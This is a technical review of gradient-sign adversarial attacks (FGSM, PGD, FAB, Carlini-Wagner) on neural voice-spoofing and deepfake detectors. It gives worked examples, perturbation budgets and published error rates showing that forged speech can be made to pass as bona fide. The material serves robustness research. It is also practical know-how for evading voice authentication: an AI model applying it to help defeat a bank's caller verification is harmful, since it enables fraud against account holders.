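# Adversarial robustness of neural spoofing detectors under gradient-sign perturbations

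## What does a spoofing detector decide, and how is it scored?

A spoofing detector is a classifier that labels a voice recording, face image or radio signal as either bona fide or spoofed. Bona fide input comes from a real person or source, while spoofed input is synthetic, converted, replayed or otherwise forged. Speech researchers often call such a classifier a "countermeasure". Its adversarial robustness is how well its labels stay correct when an attacker changes every input value by a small, bounded amount calculated to cause an error. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) say they were the first to attack speech spoofing detectors in this way.

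Speech spoofing detectors were originally developed to protect automatic speaker verification, which a bank can use to confirm a caller's identity from their voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes how verification works. At enrolment, the system turns samples of the customer's voice into a reference vector and stores it. At each later call, it computes a new vector and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Impostors rarely pass with their own voice, but often do with a synthetic copy of the customer's. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), which documents the field's most used database, lists four classes of spoofing: impersonation by a human mimic, replay of a recording, speech synthesis from text, and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

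The verifier is poorly suited to catching these attacks because it measures whose voice a recording resembles, and a good copy resembles the right one. Its speaker vectors also play down the effects of room and loudspeaker, which are essentially the only traces that a replay leaves. When Wang and colleagues plotted the vectors of real and replayed recordings, the two sets overlapped completely. They conclude that the verifier and detector need to be independent systems. The detector therefore classifies recordings as bona fide or spoofed without identifying the speaker. In their protocol, even an impostor's natural voice counts as bona fide, since rejecting that speaker is the verifier's job.

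Audio deepfakes raise nearly the same problem. In *SpecRNet*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) distinguish deepfakes, which mainly deceive people, from spoofing, which deceives verification systems. Both fields use many of the same networks, so evidence from one is relevant to the other.

### From waveform to score

One example of a convolutional detector is the smallest LCNN (light convolutional neural network) that Liu and colleagues attacked. A recording from the ASVspoof database is a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second. The detector's front end cuts it into overlapping windows of 1,724 samples, about a tenth of a second each, with a new window every 8.1 milliseconds. For each window, it computes the logarithm of the power at 863 frequencies. It keeps the first 600 windows, which cover a little under five seconds. The result is a log power spectrum, a grid of 863 frequencies by 600 windows.

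The network then processes the grid much as it would a photograph. A convolution layer slides a small filter over it, 5 by 5 values in the first layer, and at each position computes a weighted sum of the values the filter covers, using weights learned in training. Sixteen filters produce sixteen new grids, called channels, each showing where a local pattern occurs. Pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each 2 by 2 patch. Nine convolution layers and four rounds of pooling reduce the half-million input values to fewer than 8,000, and a further layer condenses these into a vector of 32 values.

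The score is the cosine of the angle between this vector and a weight vector the network learned for the bona fide class. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector labels recordings that score above it bona fide and those that score below it spoofed. Every operation from grid to score has a usable derivative, so anyone who has the weights can compute how changing any single input value would change the score.

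Many detectors compress the spectrum before passing it to the network, usually into linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC). The baseline front end of Wang and colleagues pools the power of each 20-millisecond window into 20 evenly spaced frequency bands, takes logarithms, and applies a discrete cosine transform to produce coefficients that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Adding the coefficients' first and second differences over time gives 60 numbers per window.

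### The designs that recur

Five architectures account for most of the speech evidence.

LCNN owes its character to the max-feature-map activation. Where an ordinary activation function acts on each value separately, this one splits the N channels of a layer into two halves and keeps the larger of each pair:

y(i, j, k) = max( x(i, j, k), x(i, j, k + N/2) ), for k = 1, …, N/2

Here i and j give the position in the grid and k the channel. The layer keeps the larger output from each pair of filters, which halves the number of channels. *STC Antispoofing Systems for the ASVspoof2019 Challenge* (2019) used an LCNN to compute the final score directly, whereas the team's earlier system used one only to extract features for a separate statistical model. The 2019 system's training loss forces an angular margin between the classes, so a cosine is a natural score. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and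 colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the 2019 challenge results, reports that an LCNN of this type on LFCC features was among the top five single systems for synthetic and converted speech. Liu and colleagues name it as the best of the five.

SENet, the squeeze-and-excitation network, comes from image classification. It is a residual network, so each block adds a correction to its input, and an extra module rescales each channel according to what the other channels contain. Liu and colleagues built a version with about 480,000 parameters, close to the size of their small LCNN, to compare the architectures at similar capacity.

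SpecRNet is a deepfake detector designed to need little computation. Kawa and colleagues pass LFCC features through three residual convolution blocks, each followed by an attention step that emphasises the informative channels. Two recurrent layers then process the result forwards and backwards in time, and the network outputs a single value between 0 and 1.

Jung, Kim and colleagues designed RawNet3 to recognise speakers (*Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition*, 2022). It uses a bank of learned filters, rather than a hand-built front end, to turn the raw waveform into a time-frequency representation, which three residual blocks then process. Kawa, Plata and Syga adapted it to detect deepfakes (*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, 2022) and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so.

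AASIST also takes the raw waveform, in pieces of about four seconds. Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, observed that traces of forgery may appear in particular frequencies or at particular moments, depending on the method. After a convolutional encoder, their network builds one graph whose nodes are frequency regions and another whose nodes are stretches of time. It then learns a weight for each pair of nodes, including pairs that span the two graphs. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) lists AASIST as a baseline of the later ASVspoof 5 challenge, and *SpAArSIST* (2026) still treats it as the back end to a large speech encoder pretrained by self-supervision, without human labels. Detectors with such encoders differ considerably from the small convolutional networks of 2019.

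### The ASVspoof 2019 data

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams train detectors on common data and submit scores. The 2019 edition has a "physical access" part, with simulated replays in rooms, and a "logical access" part, which supplied the data for Liu and colleagues and for AASIST. Logical access represents cases such as telephone banking, where the attacker can feed a signal into the line without using a microphone the bank controls. The bona fide speech is read English from 107 speakers, and no speaker appears in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets.

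| Set | Bona fide utterances | Spoofed utterances | Forgery methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| Development | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 11 new, 2 from training |

The evaluation set has thirteen attacks, labelled A07 to A19, but only eleven use forgery methods that are absent from training. The other two, A16 and A19, use the same algorithms as the training attacks A04 and A06. The organisers wanted detectors that generalise, which is hard. The SENet of Liu and colleagues made no errors on the development set but had an error rate of 6.1% on the evaluation set. New speakers alone can hardly explain the difference, because the development speakers were also new to the network. Even without an adversary, a near-perfect score on familiar forgeries predicts little about performance on unfamiliar ones.

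About 90% of the evaluation utterances are spoofed. A detector that labeled every utterance spoofed would be about 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance.

### Equal error rate

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when a spoofed input scores above the threshold and passes as bona fide. A false rejection occurs when a bona fide input scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Each rate is a fraction of its own class, so the EER does not depend on the ratio of spoofed to bona fide inputs.

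In this invented example, a detector scores ten recordings, and a higher score means more authentic. The five bona fide recordings score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The five spoofed ones score 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 20%, which is therefore the EER. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an EER near 50%.

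*Two Views, One Truth* (2025) still calls EER the standard metric of the field. The 2019 challenge, however, ranked teams by the tandem detection cost function, which weighs the detector's errors by their effect on a particular verifier. In *ASVspoof 2019*, the first report on the challenge, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept EER as a secondary metric and suggested that it may suit detectors used without a verifier. Published papers on attacks mostly report EER. On clean inputs, meaning those without adversarial perturbation, the five designs score as follows.

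| Detector | Input | Parameters | Clean EER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | log power spectrum | 10 million | 3.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| LCNN, small | log power spectrum | 510,000 | 6.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| SENet | log power spectrum | 480,000 | 6.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| AASIST | raw waveform | 297,000 | 1.1% (best run 0.8%) | Jung and colleagues |
| LCNN | LFCC | 467,425 | 2.3% | Kawa and colleagues |
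| SpecRNet | LFCC | 277,963 | 2.6% | Kawa and colleagues |
| RawNet3 | raw waveform | 15.5 million | 1.8% | Kawa and colleagues |

The top four rows use the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. The bottom three use a mixture of three deepfake collections, with samples from each forgery method in both the training and test data. This makes the task easier, so their figures can't be compared with those above. Small differences within a group also mean little. When Jung and colleagues retrained an earlier detector with different random seeds, its EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%.

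### What an EER above 50% means

Suppose an attacker now alters the five spoofed recordings from the example so that they score 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.30, while the bona fide scores stay the same. The error rates balance at a threshold of about 0.82, where three of the five bona fide recordings fail and three of the five spoofed ones pass, so the EER is 60%. At that threshold, a spoofed recording is more likely to be accepted than a bona fide one, and swapping the two labels would reduce errors. The ranking is only partly reversed, since the spoofed recording scores higher in 14 of the 25 possible pairs of one spoofed and one bona fide recording, up from one pair before the attack. At the old threshold of 0.50, four of the five spoofed recordings pass, but the EER does not reflect this because its threshold moves with the scores.

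Verifiers reach such values without any adversarial perturbation. The verification system of Wang and colleagues had an EER of 2.48% against impostors who spoke naturally, and 64.52% against A16, a method that stitches speech together from recorded fragments. The forgeries scored higher than the target speakers' own recordings. Yet one of the two baseline detectors separated A16 from real speech without error, helped by having the same algorithm in its training data. The reverse happened with A17, a voice conversion method, which raised the verifier's EER only to 3.92% but gave the same detector an EER of 19.62%.

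A very high EER can also result from a sign error. An EER near 100% means that the detector separates the classes well but scores them in the wrong order. In the challenge results of Todisco and colleagues, one team had an EER of 92.36% on logical access and 92.64% on physical access. A reversed sign is the most likely explanation, since flipping the scores would give about 7.6% on logical access and put the team in the middle of the table.

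### A forgery with a perturbation on top

In ordinary spoofing, the forger wants speech that resembles the target, and the detector receives the synthesis or conversion method's output unchanged. When the detector fails, it is usually because the method leaves traces unlike those in the training data. In an adversarial attack on the detector, the attacker takes an existing forgery x and adds a perturbation δ, keeping every entry of δ within a small limit, so the detector receives x + δ. The attacker relies on the synthetic voice to pass the verifier and on the perturbation to pass the detector. Kamel and colleagues call this "adversarial spoofing" and distinguish it from deepfakes and from perturbations that target the verifier. Attackers usually compute δ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones.

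Studies add δ at different points. Liu and colleagues perturb the log spectrum and then rebuild a waveform, while Kawa and colleagues perturb the audio samples directly, so the same numerical limit permits quite different changes. Kawa and colleagues also attack the full test set, including bona fide recordings, and an attack that maximises the detector's loss pushes those towards the spoofed label. A fraudster on the telephone controls only the forgery, so part of the very high EER in such an experiment can come from changes to bona fide speech that a fraudster could not make.

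## How does a gradient-sign perturbation work under a fixed budget?

A gradient-sign attack requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the detector's structure, its front end and all its weights. Few fraudsters would know this much, but researchers assume this worst case because a defence that withstands it should also withstand an attacker who knows less. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works.

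The attack reuses the machinery of training. In training, the data stay fixed while the weights change to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker instead keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

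The perturbation budget ε limits the largest absolute value in δ, called the maximum norm and written ‖δ‖∞. It does not limit how many entries change, so an attacker targeting the small LCNN can change all 517,800 values of the spectrum at once.

### The sign step

A deep network's loss is too irregular to maximise exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore replaced it with its linear approximation around x:

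L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to input value i. Each δᵢ appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, and no permitted value contributes more. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

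δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Shifting each input value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives during training, gives all of them in one backward pass.

For a linear detector with score w·x + b, the sign step shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), the largest shift the budget permits.

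Suppose such a detector has three input values and weights (2, −1, 0.5). A spoofed input scores −0.3 against a threshold of 0, so the detector correctly rejects it. The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.1. Because the loss on a spoofed input rises with the score, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, and the sign step is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The score rises by

2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

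The input now scores 0.05 and passes as bona fide.

The perturbation's signs matter as much as its size. There are eight ways to raise or lower three values by 0.1 each, and only the one that matches the gradient's signs succeeds. The next best raises the score by 0.25, to −0.05, and the average change over all eight is zero. Keeping the gradient's proportions also fails. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, that uses the gradient itself rather than its signs. If the attacker scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.05, 0.025), which raises the score by only 0.26 because the second and third values change by less than the 0.1 allowed.

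If the detector turns its score s into a probability by logistic regression, the loss on a spoofed input is log(1 + eˢ). The linear approximation predicts that the attack will raise this loss by 0.149, but the true increase is 0.164. The attack's direction is still the best possible, because the loss increases whenever the score does. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the method exact for logistic regression. They tested it on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

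For a bona fide input, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs reverse and the same budget lowers the score by 0.35. An attacker can also reduce the loss for a chosen target label, which changes the addition in the formula to a subtraction, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. With only two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, both formulas produce the same perturbation, because lowering the probability of "spoofed" raises the probability of "bona fide". In both cases, the attacker then clips the result to the valid input range, usually −1 to 1 for a waveform.

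### Projected gradient descent

A real detector's gradient changes as the input moves. With the LCNN's max-feature-map activation, for example, the derivative jumps when the larger output switches from one filter in a pair to the other. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original input, and then moves the full distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

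A detector with a single input value shows how one step can overshoot. As the value increases from 0, the score of a spoofed input rises from −0.05 to a peak of 0.02 at 0.07, then falls at the same rate. With ε = 0.1, FGSM follows the gradient at 0 and moves the value straight to 0.1, where the score is −0.01 and the detector still rejects the input. Five steps of 0.02, each with a fresh gradient, take the value to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and back to 0.06, where the score is 0.01 and the detector accepts the input.

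Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. Its update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the permitted region. Under the maximum norm, projection simply means clipping. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away, and the other values stay where they are. (The name says "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.)

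The step size α and the number of iterations K determine how much of the budget PGD can use. Liu and colleagues set α so that the steps add up to ε, which gives α = 0.1 for ε = 1 and 10 iterations. Starting from the original input, a value then reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses steps that add up to more than the budget, with 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3 for images of digits, and 7 steps of 2 and ε = 8 for small colour photographs. The surplus allows a value to reach its limit even after a reversal, and the projection keeps the perturbation within ε.

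PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move reduces the loss although a higher loss is possible elsewhere. Random restarts reduce this risk by running PGD several times from random points within the budget and keeping the result with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues used five restarts, but their steps were so short that a value starting at −0.6ε and climbing at every step reaches only +0.4ε. Their PGD results may therefore understate what the same budget allows.

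Restarts seem to bring limited gains on images. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture rests on two image collections, so applying it to speech detectors is an extrapolation. The attack settings still mattered. A digit classifier they had trained to resist attack was 95.6% accurate under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, all at the same ε.

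### Maximum norm and Euclidean norm

The maximum norm limits the largest single change, whereas the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, limits the overall energy of the perturbation. Under a Euclidean budget, the best step for a linear score is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. This step changes values with larger weights more.

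In the three-value example, ‖w‖₂ is 2.29. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the attacker can shift the score by only 0.23, and the attack fails. This comparison is uneven, though, because the successful sign step had a Euclidean length of 0.17. With a Euclidean budget of 0.17, the attacker can shift the score by about 0.40, more than the sign step did, but this requires changing the first value by 0.15, which exceeds the maximum-norm budget.

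On audio, per-sample and Euclidean budgets that allow similar energy differ numerically by orders of magnitude. Kawa and colleagues tested three budgets for each attack, with ε from 0.0005 to 0.001 for FGSM and from 0.1 to 0.2 for a Euclidean version of PGD, which is about 200 times larger. The clips last about four seconds, or 64,000 samples, so a change of 0.0005 to every sample has a Euclidean length of 0.0005 × √64,000, or about 0.13, and a change of 0.001 has a length of about 0.25. The PGD perturbations therefore had slightly less energy than the FGSM ones at each of the three levels. However, the Euclidean limit permits a change of 0.1 to a single sample, which a listener could hear as a click.

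Neither norm measures what people hear or see. Carlini and Wagner make this point about images and leave the search for a better measure to others. Kawa and colleagues relied on listeners instead. Ten volunteers rated attacked samples, and the researchers chose three levels for each attack, one imperceptible and two noticeable but acceptable.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD look for the perturbation that increases the loss most within a fixed budget, whereas other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. For a linear detector, the size of that smallest perturbation under the maximum norm is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, this is 0.3 / 3.5, or about 0.086, so the attacker's budget of 0.1 was slightly more than enough. Under the Euclidean norm, the divisor is ‖w‖₂ and the size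 is 0.13.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) applies this formula repeatedly to a nonlinear network. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) treat the decision boundary near the current point as flat and move onto it, with a pull towards the original input. When the label changes, the algorithm moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again from there, so it follows the boundary towards smaller perturbations. A final search along the line to the original shrinks the perturbation further.

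A single run of an attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives a distance for each input, and those distances give the success rate at every budget. If three recordings need changes of 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.003, an attacker with ε = 0.001 can change the detector's decision on two of them. PGD would need a new run for each ε. However, the distances are upper bounds, because a better search might find a smaller change. Croce and Hein found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

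Kawa and colleagues also ran FAB with η = 10, 20 and 30. In Croce and Hein's algorithm, η controls how far each step overshoots the estimated boundary, and they describe the overshoot as small. Higher η distorted the audio more in Kawa and colleagues' tests, but η does not cap the perturbation as a budget does, so a FAB result at η = 10 has no equivalent ε.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty that applies until the wrong label wins by a chosen margin κ. A larger c gives more weight to fooling the detector relative to keeping the perturbation small. Kayhan and Yan ran the attack for 200 steps with c = 1 and κ = 10. A margin that large pushes a forgery well past the decision boundary, so their perturbations are larger than the smallest that would work.

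### A budget needs a unit

The value of ε means little without the scale of the input. Mądry and colleagues' budget of 8 for colour photographs is smaller than their 0.3 for digits, because the photographs' pixel values run from 0 to 255 and 8/255 is about 0.03. Carlini and Wagner avoid this confusion by stating that all their distances assume pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. In audio, an attacker whose ε exceeds a recording's peak amplitude can replace it with silence.

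Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of ε on the precision of the data. A camera that stores 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Audio budgets are well above the equivalent limit. One step of a 16-bit recording is about 0.00003 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is about 33 steps. Saving the attacked file at 16 bits therefore barely alters the perturbation.

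For a waveform, a signal-to-noise ratio is more informative. A sign perturbation changes every sample by exactly ε, so its root-mean-square level is also ε. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05 and ε is 0.001, the ratio is

20 · log₁₀(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ 34 dB

At the same speech level, the smallest FGSM budget of Kawa and colleagues, 0.0005, gives a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 40 dB. Kayhan and Yan allowed 0.005, which gives 20 dB if every sample changes by the full amount. The ratio also depends on the recording. Speech at a level of 0.01 would have a ratio of only 20 dB at ε = 0.001. The perturbation is as strong in the pauses as in the words, but the pauses have little sound to mask it.

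On a logarithmic spectrum, adding a number multiplies the power. The factor depends on the logarithm, which makes an unlabelled ε highly ambiguous. Liu and colleagues used budgets of 0.1, 1 and 5, with these possible meanings:

| ε | Natural logarithm | Base-10 logarithm | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | power × 1.11 | power × 1.26 | power × 1.02 |
| 1 | power × 2.7 | power × 10 | power × 1.26 |
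| 5 | power × 148 | power × 100,000 | power × 3.2 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of its input, which it calls a "raw log power magnitude spectrum" without giving a base or mentioning decibels. In its listening test, five listeners compared 50 pairs, each containing an original recording and a version attacked with PGD at ε = 5, and had to say which of the two matched a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. Listeners would probably notice power changes of up to 148-fold across the whole spectrum, which a natural log would allow, but they might miss the 3.2-fold changes allowed if the unit is decibels. The result therefore favours decibels, but it isn't conclusive because PGD need not use its full allowance everywhere.

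Kayhan and Yan use spectrograms in a defence that filters suspicious audio. They express magnitude in decibels and map the range from −120 to 25 dB onto 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 on that scale is 1.45 dB.

### From altered features back to sound

A caller can only send sound to a bank, so an attacker who has altered a spectrum must turn it back into a waveform. The log spectrum omits the phase of each frequency, which is the wave's position in its cycle. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the audio by combining the altered magnitudes with the phase from the original recording. The detector's front end then analysed the rebuilt audio.

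The spectrum from this second analysis generally differs from the one the attacker designed. The windows overlap so heavily that each audio sample falls within about 13 of them, and the grid holds six or seven magnitudes per sample. An attacker can set all these magnitudes independently, but in a real waveform they depend on one another, so almost no altered grid corresponds exactly to any sound. Rebuilding the audio blends the overlapping windows into a compromise.

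Suppose a steady tone spans two overlapping, equally weighted windows, and the attacker raises it by 5 dB in one and lowers it by 5 dB in the other. The amplitudes become 1.78 and 0.56 times the original, which average to 1.17 in the overlap. The tone there is about 1.4 dB louder, and the contrast between the windows has disappeared. Changes that agree from one window to the next are preserved much better. Some values may change by more than ε, because uneven changes to a loud frequency can leak energy into a quiet neighbouring one.

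The same calculation gives another reason to doubt the natural logarithm. With ε = 5 in natural units, the two amplitudes would be 12.2 and 0.08 times the original, and their average would be 6.1. Blending would leave the tone almost 16 dB louder, which a listener would notice.

Liu and colleagues attacked the detector with the rebuilt audio, so their reported error rates include any weakening of the attack caused by rebuilding. However, their ε applies to the spectrum before rebuilding, so it doesn't measure how much the detector's input changed. Feeding altered features directly into the network would avoid this mismatch, but the attacker would need access to the inside of the bank's system.

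An attacker who perturbs the waveform directly doesn't need to rebuild audio from perturbed features. Framing, Fourier transforms, logarithms and cosine transforms all have usable derivatives, so the attacker can compute the gradient through the front end to each audio sample. Kawa and colleagues did this for the detectors that read LFCC features. Kayhan and Yan attacked three detectors that take raw waveforms, perturbing only forgeries that the detector had correctly rejected. In both cases, the budget applies to the audio a caller would send.

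## How badly do convolutional detectors fail after ordinary training?

Ordinary training uses only clean recordings. Engineers usually add precautions against overfitting, such as switching off parts of the network at random or penalising large weights, which help a detector cope with new speakers and new forgeries. Liu and colleagues used both precautions for their two LCNNs and penalised large weights in their SENet. The resulting detectors were good by the standards of 2019. The large LCNN roughly matched the challenge entry it copied, and the SENet beat the best single network of the team whose design it followed. All three failed under white-box attack, as these EERs on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set show:

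| Detector | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, small | 6.2% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet | 6.1% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

At ε = 0.1, FGSM adds less than two points to each detector's EER. At ε = 5, it brings all three EERs close to 50%, where scores are almost useless for telling real speech from forgeries. PGD does much more damage. It raises EERs above 50% at ε = 1, and at ε = 5 it makes forgeries usually score higher than real speech. For the large LCNN, raising ε from 1 to 5 adds 12 points to the EER under FGSM and 39 under PGD.

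These EERs set a minimum for the larger of the two error rates at any fixed threshold, though they aren't attack success rates. Moving the threshold away from the point where the two rates are equal lowers one only by raising the other. Under PGD at ε = 5, the large LCNN therefore mislabels at least 93.1% of the forgeries or at least 93.1% of the bona fide recordings, wherever the operator has set the threshold.

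If the attacker perturbs only forgeries, any new errors must be on forgeries, because the detector handles bona fide speech as before. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they also perturbed bona fide recordings. Their only result at a fixed threshold, set at the EER point of the evaluation set, is for a single forgery that passed as bona fide after PGD at ε = 5.

The table doesn't support a ranking of the architectures. At ε = 1, the large LCNN has the highest EER of the three under FGSM and the lowest under PGD. At ε = 5, it has the highest under PGD. Its twenty-fold larger parameter count seems to help against PGD only at small ε, but with one trained network per design, some of these differences could be due to chance.

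The training loss made no obvious difference either. The small LCNN and the SENet have about the same number of parameters, but only the LCNN's loss forces an angular margin between the classes. Its EER under PGD was still higher than the SENet's at all three budgets. The two networks also differ in architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, but it gives no reason to expect that a margin protects a detector.

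### How much the listening test can show

The 93.1% result would matter less if the attack audibly damaged the speech. Liu and colleagues' listening test used recordings from this same attack on the large LCNN. If each of the five listeners judged all 50 pairs, their score of 48.4% means they answered correctly 121 times out of 250.

If the 250 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers would run from about 42% to 55%. A listener who hears the difference in a fraction d of the pairs and guesses on the rest would be right 50% + d/2 of the time, so the upper end of the interval allows for an audible difference in about 9% of the pairs. The real uncertainty is larger because all the answers came from five people, and one person with sharper hearing could change the result.

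The listening test was also strict because listeners could compare each recording directly with its original, which a bank employee on the telephone can't do, and because it used the largest budget. Perturbations at ε = 1 should be harder to hear, and PGD at that budget already gave EERs of 54% to 74%. The test is reasonable evidence that most of the attacked recordings sounded like the originals to ordinary listeners, but it was too small to rule out audible traces in some of them.

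### Attacks on the waveform

An attacker who changes the audio samples directly can do as much damage. Kawa and colleagues trained their detectors for ten epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Their test set held 5,000 forgeries made with more than 100 methods and about 3,400 real recordings. Every forgery method also appeared in training, so the failures can't be due to unfamiliar methods.

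The budgets for FGSM and PGD use different norms, but the study also includes mel-cepstral distortion, which applies to every attack. This measure compares the overall spectral shape of two recordings, and a lower value means the attacked version is closer to the original. The distortion figures are averages over the successfully attacked samples.

| Attack | Setting | Distortion | LCNN, EER | SpecRNet, EER |
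|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.0005 | 2.60 | 81.3% | 96.8% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.00075 | 3.46 | 76.9% | 93.9% |
| FGSM | ε = 0.001 | 4.18 | 70.7% | 87.2% |
| Euclidean PGD | ε = 0.1 | 2.45 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Euclidean PGD | ε = 0.15 | 3.64 | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Euclidean PGD | ε = 0.2 | 4.50 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| FAB | η = 10 | 2.31 | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| FAB | η = 20 | 3.51 | 63.2% | 73.9% |
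| FAB | η = 30 | 4.47 | 63.2% | 76.1% |

The first row for each attack shows the perturbation level that the ten volunteers judged imperceptible. Even at this level, the LCNN's EER is 81% under FGSM and 95% under PGD. PGD's greater effect isn't due to a larger budget, since it causes slightly less distortion than FGSM here. Oddly, FGSM becomes less effective as its budget grows. RawNet3, the third and largest detector in the study, was more robust to FGSM and PGD, but not to FAB.

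These results don't show how large a perturbation must be before the detectors start to fail. Liu and colleagues tested a budget small enough to leave the detectors nearly intact, but the smallest budget Kawa and colleagues tested already makes both networks useless. An attack with ε = 0.0001, for example, might have a small effect or one almost as large as Kawa and colleagues found at their smallest budget.

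Both studies tested an LCNN under FGSM. Its EER stayed just below 50% in the first study and exceeded 70% throughout the second. The second LCNN used LFCC features and different training data, and its perturbations had not gone through the step of rebuilding audio from a spectrum. Kawa and colleagues also attacked real recordings. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Success at a fixed threshold

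Kayhan and Yan measured how many forgeries passed after being perturbed, which is closer to what a fraudster cares about. They used publicly available, already trained versions of three detectors and set each detector's threshold at its EER point. They perturbed 600 forgeries that the detectors had correctly rejected and left the bona fide recordings alone.

The three detectors are AASIST, RawGAT-ST and Res-TSSDNet. AASIST and RawGAT-ST are related designs that build graphs over frequency and time, while Res-TSSDNet is a residual network that works directly on audio samples. The table gives each attack's success rate, then the EER when the same attacked forgeries are scored alongside 600 real recordings.

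| Detector | Clean EER | PGD, maximum norm | PGD, Euclidean norm | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% | 94.0% success, 61.9% EER | 94.5% success, 49.4% EER | 95.0% success, 46.5% EER |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% | 73.2% success, 21.0% EER | 91.2% success, 26.5% EER | 97.9% success, 20.7% EER |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2% | 82.5% success, 57.5% EER | 97.8% success, 50.1% EER | 100% success, 38.5% EER |

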